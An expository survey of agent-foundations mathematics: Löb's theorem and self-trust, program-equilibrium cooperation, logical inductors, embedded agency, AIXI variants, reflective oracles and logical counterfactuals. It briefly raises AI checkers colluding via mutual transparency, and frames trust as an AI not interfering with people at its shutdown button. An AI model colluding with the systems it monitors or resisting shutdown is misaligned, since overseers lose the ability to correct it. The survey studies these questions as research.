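The simplest repair gives the successor a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is PA and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the successor uses T₀ and has no weaker theory in the sequence to give its own successor. Starting with a larger n only delays this, and each successor can prove less than its parent, when self-improvement should make successors more capable.

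Another repair discussed by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory in every generation. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with this axiom for every formula φ:

if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the goal is to avoid a disaster for the next κ steps. The successor acts only if it has proved there will be no disaster for κ steps after it takes over. From the axiom, the parent can conclude only that there will be none for κ − 1 steps. But the parent's own step comes first, and the parent can check that step directly, so the total is again κ steps. The successor can reason about its own successor in the same way.

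The theory avoids Löb's theorem because each act of trust uses up one step. It is also sound whatever number κ stands for, because the new axiom has no effect when κ is 0, and if the theory is sound for one number, it is sound for the next. However, goals must come with a countdown, as in "no disaster for κ steps", which rules out goals like "press the button eventually".

Goals of the second kind also show why unlimited trust would be a mistake. Suppose an agent must ensure that a button gets pressed, and may leave this to its successor if it can prove that the successor will get it done. The successor acts only on plans that it has proved will get the button pressed. An agent that fully trusted those proofs would leave the button to its successor, which would leave it to the next one, and nobody would ever press it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. Löb's theorem prevents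 it by ruling out that degree of trust.

### Trust in probabilities

Perhaps an agent could trust itself if it used probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way to assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences that mention P. They wanted the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" to have probability 1 whenever it is true, so that an agent using P would know its own probabilities to any desired precision.

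The hard case resembles the sentence about its own market price:

L ↔ P(L) < 1/2.

Suppose P(L) were 0.3. P would then assign probability 1 to P(L) lying between 0.2 and 0.4. Since L states that P(L) is below 1/2, P would also have to assign probability 1 to L, which contradicts the value of 0.3. If P(L) were 0.7, P would have to assign L probability 0, which is also a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every value except 1/2. P then assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, and to every narrower range around 1/2, but assigns probability 1/2 to P(L) being below 1/2. Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that probabilities exist that handle every such sentence at once.

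MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem about arithmetical truth. P comes as close to describing itself as one could reasonably ask, but no program can compute it. An agent can also know its own probabilities without trusting them. Conditional on P(L) being below 1/2, P assigns L probability 1, which disagrees with the assumed value.

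Logical inductors, unlike P, are computable, and they do come to defer to their own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a sentence φ and a threshold p, the beliefs on day n satisfy, in the limit,

E[φ · H] ≥ p · E[H].

Here φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. H is 1 if the inductor's price for φ on some chosen later day will be clearly above p, 0 if it will be p or lower, and rises gradually in between. So the inductor's current confidence in φ, conditional on its later confidence being above 90%, is already at least about 90%. If it weren't, a trader could profit from the difference between today's prices and the later ones. H rises gradually because of sentences like L, which are also why traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices.

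Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor comes to assign high probability to the claim that its theory has no contradictions below a certain length, and that this limit can grow with the day at any computable rate. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the inductor needs no proof of the claim, much as mathematicians trust arithmetic without one.

However, the theorem is about beliefs, and the parent's problem was about actions. An inductor can defer to its later probability for φ without having any estimate of whether its later self will choose well. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and only for the inductor's own later prices, not those of a successor with a different design.

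### Two programs that trust each other

Löb's theorem, which stops a parent from trusting its successor, can also make two unrelated agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Critch uses in the paper discussed below, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, and two copies would each get 2. But if one program's code had an extra comment, the two would no longer match and both would defect.

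*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. But let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". By their design,

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Suppose PA proved "A and B". It would then prove B, so the first FairBot would cooperate, and it would prove A, so the second would too. PA can follow this argument, so it proves

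□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and the two FairBots cooperate.

The parent needed a statement of this form for every action its successor might take, whether or not the claim about that action was true, and could never have them all. Cooperation between FairBots requires only one such statement, and the design of the programs supplies it, because a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation. The FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems. As long as PA proves only true things about the programs, a defector can't exploit the FairBots.

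FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. A variant, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one search fails would prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, PrudentBot therefore has to run this check in a stronger theory than PA, just as a parent in the descending chain needs a stronger theory than its child.

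### Proofs of limited length

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do when playing each other. At first, all of them either predicted that both searches would end without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

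In fact, the two programs cooperate once k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate with budget k, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k symbols". By design, □ₖ p(k) → p(k) for every k. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies p(k) for every k above some threshold. The regress never appears because one general argument of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k down, or about seven for a budget of a million, so the whole proof fits within the budget once k is large enough. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different budgets, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

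The published proof had a gap that went unnoticed for years. *Math for AI safety* recounts that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof checker Lean to prove a bounded Löb theorem for one fully specified proof system, an extension of PA. Critch had assumed that any proof can be verified inside the system by another proof at most a constant factor longer. Duclaux's group proves a weaker polynomial bound and shows that it is enough. Their result still doesn't establish how large k must be, which *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem.

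Löb's theorem keeps surprising experts. In 2022 Critch and two co-authors described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They said it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because the program would not cooperate. The program would find that proof and defect. So if the program's defection is provable, it defects, and Löb's theorem then implies that its defection is provable.

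Limiting proof length also brings back the original obstacle in a new form. Consider a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because then it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, and "this program defects" is true but has no proof within k symbols. A search can therefore fail even when no proof of that failure fits within the search's own length limit.

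This leaves some games undecided. Duclaux and colleagues match the bounded FairBot with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is a particular third program. FairBot isn't that program, so the opponent's search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in turn, FairBot must prove, within its own budget, that a search with the same budget fails. If FairBot could always do this, then for large n the theory could prove in roughly n symbols that no contradiction can be derived from it in about n symbols. Nobody knows whether the theory can prove this, so FairBot may defect against a program certain to cooperate with it.

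The cooperation may be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in it partly because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same kind of transparency to collude.

### What the obstacle applies to

Löb's theorem is proven, but its importance for AI depends on whether an agent needs proof before it acts. People often leave decisions to colleagues and to their future selves on good evidence, without proof. The best reason to want proof is that errors accumulate. If an agent rewrites itself a billion times and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. This is a reason to require very high confidence in each rewrite, but less clearly a reason to require certainty or to build an agent that treats anything short of a proof as worthless.

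The obstacle also depends on the agent being free to rewrite everything, including the rules by which it judges rewrites. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, suggests keeping some top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the parts below it become powerful. Designers might then be able to argue that the system is safe without solving the general problem. This seems reasonable for a system that people design and supervise, but it wouldn't help if the system could build a separate successor without the fixed level.

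The original argument therefore holds only in part. A parent can have good reasons to trust a successor like itself, but it can't derive unlimited trust from the theory they share. Studying proof-based agents revealed this difficulty but also made it seem more general than it is.

### Tiling without proof

Avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't by itself explain why an agent should trust its successor. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some first results. It defines one agent as trusting another if it would rather not modify the other agent when given the chance. By this definition, an AI system trusts the people at its shutdown button if it doesn't want to interfere with them.

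Demski and colleagues consider agents that maximize expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In the easiest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire its circuits and then behave differently, while another has it only pretend to rewire them but behave in the same new way. Demski and colleagues assume that the world responds only to outward behaviour, so the two policies are worth the same, and the robot never has to rewire itself to get what it wants. They find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation, leaving no later decision for it to trust.

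They then consider an agent that makes each choice separately. Such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, then

red is worth 5q

green is worth 10(1 − q),

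and it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. An agent that expects this of itself has a reason to modify itself. The theorem has to assume such cases away.

In the most interesting version, the agent knows only that its later self will follow the same decision rule, not what it will do. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. But they allow each modification to change only one later choice and rely on a strong assumption about how the agent estimates the value of choices it hasn't worked out yet.

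Suppose the agent values making its later self go left at 7 and making it go right at 3. The later self will go left. The assumption requires the agent to value "whatever my later self judges best" at 7 or more, even before it has worked out which way that is. If it values this at only 6, it would rather force its later self to go left. Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they concede that it almost violates the principle that a parent needn't predict its successor.

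A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the assumption with an approximate one. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, no modification looks more than ε better than staying unchanged. In the example, ε is 1. The proof doesn't amplify the error, but the agent will still want to modify itself unless learning drives ε towards zero for all available modifications at once.

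Logical induction seems the natural theory to supply such learning, but two obstacles remain. First, an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Second, to plan for what it might come to believe, the agent needs probabilities for sentences that describe its whole state of belief. At any time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all of those probabilities is far longer than any of these sentences, so it isn't one of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that deals with these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions on it would yield a better tiling theorem, though they expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

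## Agents inside the world they model

A parent and the successor it builds are in the same world, and so is everything the parent uses to reason about the successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that logical uncertainty, corrigibility and trust in successors are all hard partly because a real agent is inside the world it is trying to understand. Their essay, which they call an "informal survey", mostly explains what is confusing about such agents rather than proposing definitions. Later researchers have turned parts of it into theorems, mainly by changing AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent.

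### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he is clever enough to hold in his mind every game he might be playing. Emmy is a robot, and the world she wants to change contains her. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than her world, she can think about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant derive four problem areas from these differences:

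| Area | Alexei | Emmy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The game turns button presses into pictures, so he can compare the results of different presses. | Her choice is one more fact about the world, and she only ever makes one. |
| Embedded world-models | He can store complete descriptions of every possible game. | She can't store even one complete description of her world. |
| Robust delegation | He never changes. | She can rewrite herself or build a successor, and wants her goals to survive. |
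| Subsystem alignment | He can treat himself as an indivisible atom. | A part of her that she sets to making money might wreck the world to make more. |

The areas overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which events count as results of her own action.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI explains how an agent like Alexei works, and they would like an equally good theory for Emmy. AIXI combines Solomonoff's theory of induction with planning. At each step the agent sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with m as the last step, it chooses

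aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The brackets after each max or Σ contain what it ranges over. In the last sum, q ranges over all programs that, given the actions a₁ … aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI multiplies the future rewards by these weights. It then works backwards from step m, summing over all the observations and rewards the environment might send back and picking the best action at each step.

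For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the shorter program a probability of 0.8. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and the longer one gives a reward of 3 for going right, with no other rewards, then the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left.

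People have long made two informal objections to AIXI as a model of agents like Emmy. The first is that AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. If the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the first one's hypotheses, and the theorems showing that it will learn no longer apply.

The other charge is that AIXI may not recognize that it can be damaged. The formula contains a max for every future step, so AIXI plans as though it will still be choosing at step m whatever happens in between. A robot running something like AIXI could consider dropping an anvil on its own computer. Some of its hypotheses might predict no reward afterward, but none could predict that the anvil would change how it chooses.

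### Predicting actions and rewards together

An obvious repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions as it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that produce the whole history, including the agent's actions. They say that researchers usually assumed this agent would fail, but that nobody had proved it.

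They tested it on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule, in the sense that the probability it assigns to the complete series of correct rewards falls towards 0. With ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of actions.

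The failure depends on not rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because a program may stop or run forever without producing another symbol. For example, they might be 0.6 for a reward of 0 and 0.1 for a reward of 1, with the remaining 0.3 on there being no next symbol. Rescaling gives 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this rescaling, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Together, the two results imply that the original version keeps assigning too much probability to there being no next symbol, rather than to the wrong reward.

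It is also unclear whether the failure would ever happen. The theorem lets an adversary pick the actions, which must form a sequence that no computer could produce. Joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody knows whether it would pick such a sequence. It is an open question whether rescaling is enough for environments that involve chance. The charge that the agent can't include itself is true of joint AIXI as well, since its actions still come from a calculation beyond any of its hypotheses, but this may do less harm than critics expected.

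Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about the anvil. They mention a much more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world, so the world can overwrite it. The model seems to capture every problem Emmy has, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### The grain of truth problem

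Game theorists had already met the difficulty of modeling a world that includes oneself. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked when players who don't know one another's strategies will learn to predict each other. They answered that each player's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", which is roughly some positive probability on the strategies the others use. Even a tiny probability is enough, because a player who initially gives the true strategies a probability of 1/1,024 will lose at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of predictive accuracy over the whole game, compared with someone who knew them from the start. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if such players also maximize their expected payoffs in an infinitely repeated game, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

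Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. Suppose each player has a list of strategies that the other might use. One player's best response to their list may not be on the other player's list. Adding it to that list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list, and so on. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that list.

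One short list of this kind, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until a set round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect. A player who is nearly sure that the opponent will stop cooperating at a certain round does best to stop just before it, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list works only for one known game. The list of all computable strategies is much more useful, but it fails for the same reason as AIXI, because the best response to it may not be computable. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe a series of impossibility results and report that it took 22 years to find a rich class of strategies that worked.

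### Reflective oracles

The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't calculate. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If T might run forever without an output, the oracle divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1 in some fixed way.

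The game of matching pennies shows why the oracle has to randomize. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match and Ben wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with probability above 1/2. Anna shows heads if the answer is yes, and Ben shows tails if the answer is yes. Let s be the probability that the oracle says yes to Anna, and t the probability that it says yes to Ben. Then

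Anna shows heads with probability s

Ben shows heads with probability 1 − t.

If s were above 1/2, the oracle would have to tell Ben yes, so t would be 1 and Ben would never show heads. But then the oracle would have to tell Anna no, and s would be 0. If s were below 1/2, t would be 0, Ben would always show heads, and s would have to be 1. So s must be 1/2. The oracle can then give Ben either answer, but t must also be 1/2, because any other value would force s to be 0 or 1. Both players therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither program contains a random step of its own.

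The correct answers depend on what the programs do, and what the programs do depends on the answers, so it isn't obvious that one oracle can answer correctly for every program at once. If every question is assigned some probability of a yes, those probabilities determine how the programs behave, and that behaviour determines which assignments would have been correct. Fallenstein and her co-authors needed an assignment that is correct for the programs using it. One is guaranteed to exist by a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist. The theorem applies because the oracle may answer yes with any probability when the program's probability is exactly p, so the required answer never jumps from no to yes.

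This argument doesn't show how to find the oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program can approximate its answers in the limit, but without known error bounds, as with a logical inductor's final beliefs. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable, so the version that can reason about equally powerful agents is easier to approximate in this respect.

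### Players who learn to predict each other

Now consider all the strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle. They include every computable strategy. They also include the best responses to beliefs about these strategies, because the oracle can choose between actions. Say that left is worth 0.7 to a player and right is worth 0.4. The player asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

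1/2 · (0.7 − 0.4 + 1) = 0.65,

and goes left if the oracle says that this is above 1/2. A player with only an ordinary computer could calculate the two values more and more precisely, but if they were exactly equal, it might never find out and never act. The oracle handles a tie by answering one way or the other, and then either action is fine.

Leike and his co-authors used this in 2016 to solve the problem for players who don't know the rules of their game. Their players use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within any given margin of the best response approaches 1. The players draw at random because one that only maximizes expected reward may think exploring is too dangerous and never learn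 otherwise.

Wyeth and colleagues state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and don't explore for the sake of it. The 2016 paper didn't do this correctly. Wyeth and colleagues also give more complete proofs for unknown games, allow any finite number of actions, and show that all the strategies are limit-computable.

This has to be consistent with the earlier impossibility results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that after small random real numbers are added to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, the players almost never learn to predict each other. Rational players randomize only when two actions are worth exactly the same, and random changes to the payoffs make exact ties extremely unlikely. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their payoffs are computable, so nobody can change them by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle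 can also influence the players' beliefs by how it divides up the missing probability of programs that never finish, and this is enough to make the two actions worth exactly the same.

The reply is correct, but it relies heavily on the oracle. The players can predict one another because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify assuming a shared oracle for people, although they suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

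### Agents that predict themselves

The players in these games can have hypotheses about one another, but each still treats its own actions as inputs to the world from outside. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), an agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", programs that generate its actions as well as its observations and rewards. Joint AIXI also has hypotheses of this kind, but none of them matches its own behaviour.

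To include it, Meulemans and colleagues define a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictor, ρ, such as "After history h, does ρ give the next bit b a probability greater than p?" The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind that can consult the oracle, so the predictor and the oracle depend on each other. Their main existence theorem is that a consistent pair exists for every suitable choice of weights. As with reflective oracles, the oracle may answer randomly when the probability is exactly p.

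The new oracle doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that never finish, so ρ is closer to Solomonoff's original theory. But all the agents have to start with the same weights, and before writing each bit, a program must set a limit on its oracle queries. Perfect planning over an unlimited future would need too many queries, so the agents plan further ahead and more accurately as time goes on. Meulemans and colleagues also carry out the construction with ordinary reflective oracles, which allow different weights and unlimited planning. In both versions, a computable world containing several of these agents is one of their hypotheses, so each agent's predictions of itself and the others become accurate.

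An agent that predicts its own actions can notice that they are related to other agents' actions. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with Critch's payoffs again (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the other player is a copy that will do the same as it does, and otherwise expects the other player to toss a coin. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If it defects, that probability is only 0.1. The two actions are worth

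cooperating: 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 0 = 1.8

defecting: 0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.2.

The agent cooperates. A player that treated its own choice as independent of the other's, and expected cooperation half the time, would defect, because it would value defecting at 2 and cooperating at 1. With these payoffs, the embedded agent cooperates whenever it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy. The embedded agent's reasoning is that of evidential decision theory, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational.

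Meulemans and colleagues argue that the agent expects to find agents like itself because it prefers simple hypotheses. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing it and a copy separately takes 2,000, but a program that uses the same description twice needs only slightly more than 1,000. They prove that a Solomonoff prior always links agent and environment in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs, regardless of the programming language used to measure description length.

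Their agents don't always end up cooperating. They reach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic way of behaving is an agent's best response under some initial beliefs. Two copies could therefore defect forever, each convinced that the other would respond to cooperation by defecting. Predicting its own actions may make such traps worse for an agent, because it can treat having done something unusual as evidence that it lives in a bad world.

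### When the true world isn't on the list

Reflective oracles let an agent refer to itself and let several agents predict one another without an endless regress. But these agents have unlimited computing power, and each agent's hypotheses include a complete description of its world. Emmy is smaller than her world and has no such description, so the theorems don't cover one of the main differences between her and Alexei. Meulemans and colleagues say that practical approximations of their agents will probably lose the grain of truth, and leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

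Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, is meant for worlds too large to model. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis H is a convex set of distributions, and the agent chooses the action a with the best worst case:

max over a of the minimum, over P in H, of E_P[U(a)].

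This lets the agent know one thing about the world without having an opinion on the rest. Suppose every second bit in a sequence is 0, while the others come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0. The agent will pay 90 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the next predictable bit is 0. It won't pay even 10 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a given complicated bit is 0, or for one that returns $1 if that bit is 1, because in the worst case each ticket is worthless. But it will buy both together for 20 cents, since one of them must return $1.

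Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution as the agent learns, so that its later decisions stay consistent with its earlier plans. One is a weight, and the other records the utility from possibilities the agent has already ruled out. Such an agent can do well in a world it could never fully describe, as long as one of its partial hypotheses is true. However, the guarantee is only as strong as that hypothesis. If the agent knows only that every second bit is 0, it has no guaranteed gain from betting on any single one of the other bits.

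### Where the agent ends

AIXI and its successors have a fixed boundary between the agent's actions and what it observes. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, the boundary depends on how one describes the world. A frame consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways everything else could be, and a function that assigns a possible world a · e to each pair. The same worlds can have many frames. For example, the agent might be a person in one frame, with her notebook as part of the environment, and both the person and the notebook in another.

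Control and observation then become properties of a frame. An agent controls whether a light is on if it has one option that ensures the light is on in every environment, and another that ensures it is off in every environment. It observes whether the light is on if, for any two options, it also has the option of doing one if the light is on and the other if it is off. No agent can both control and observe the same fact. If it could, it would have an option that ensures the light is off if it is on, and on if it is off. That is a contradiction in either case, so there could be no environments. An agent can still see that the light is on now and turn it off later, because the light's state now and its state later are different facts.

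A frame assumes a function from an agent's options to possible worlds, and lets people compare different boundaries between the agent and its environment. It doesn't explain how the agent could discover that function. Demski and Garrabrant's complaint was that Emmy has no such function, because only one of her options ever happens.

There is also no theory yet of how an embedded agent should change itself. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the reflective version of AIXI would treat self-improvement, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure. Their framework can at least represent the anvil. A universe can stop producing symbols, which they interpret as the end of the universe and of the agent in it, or it can continue with the agent's actions altered. An agent that plans a few steps ahead and relies on its self-predictions after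 that could in principle foresee such damage. But they also prove that agents that always plan the same number of steps don't always learn to act optimally. The fully optimal planner replaces its predictions of its own actions with the actions it would like to take, so it again assumes that it will keep choosing its actions as long as the universe continues.

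## What would happen if I acted otherwise?

To choose well, an agent must compare what would happen under each of its options. But a program that can read its own code may be able to prove which option it will take, and then taking any other option is logically impossible. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if a fixed program gave an output that it doesn't give. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that defining the best decision in a deterministic world requires a theory of such statements, and that no satisfactory theory existed. Researchers have since handled some special cases and found a way to avoid logical counterfactuals in others, but they still have no general definition.

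### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent A and its universe U are programs that can refer to each other's code. U returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent works as follows:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
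2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take $5.
3. Otherwise, take $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
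3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. In logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, it is true. The agent's theory can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. It has correctly proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing", but the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is self-fulfilling, like the one that makes two FairBots cooperate.

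An agent that looked for short proofs first would take the $10 here, because U's code is simple. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated universe the agent may find one first.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it does is 0/0. With a little uncertainty the probability is defined, but it may not be sensible. Suppose the right-hand road is worth 10 and the left-hand road 5. The agent is almost sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would also crash and lose 100. It then expects −90 from going right, so it goes left. Soares and Fallenstein argue that conditioning on an action brings in its probable causes, which are irrelevant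 to where the action leads.

### Acting against the proof

In the standard patch, the agent first looks, for each action, for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action at once. Suppose its theory proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". From U's code, it can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10". Together, these imply that A isn't 10. But on finding a proof of that, the agent would take the $10, so the theory would have proved something false. A theory that proves only true statements therefore can't contain the spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10.

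Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar rule for agents that use probabilities, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. Such an agent sometimes tries every action, so it can learn what each one leads to. However, it only learns what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. An unpredictable theft might go well, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may treat it as a one-off anomaly, but the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

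An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, keeps to the policy it would have chosen in advance. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, Alice receives a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. The two policies cost her on average

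showing low cards: 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = $0.50

never showing: (1/2)² = $0.25.

An updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden.

Modal versions of the theory describe the agent and its problem in provability logic and let the agent search through all proofs. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. One can show that this agent gets the best available outcome if its theory proves only true statements, is strong enough, and can prove that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. The proof has three steps:

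1. For each action, imagine a trivial program that always takes it. A strong enough theory can prove what that program would get. For problems written in provability logic, it is enough to add finitely many true statements about consistency to Peano arithmetic (PA).
2. Because only the action matters, the theory also proves that the agent would get the same as the trivial program if it took the same action.
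3. The theory can't prove that any action leads to something better than the best available outcome. If it did, the agent would take that action and the proof would turn out to be wrong. So the agent works down to the best available outcome, finds a proof and acts on it.

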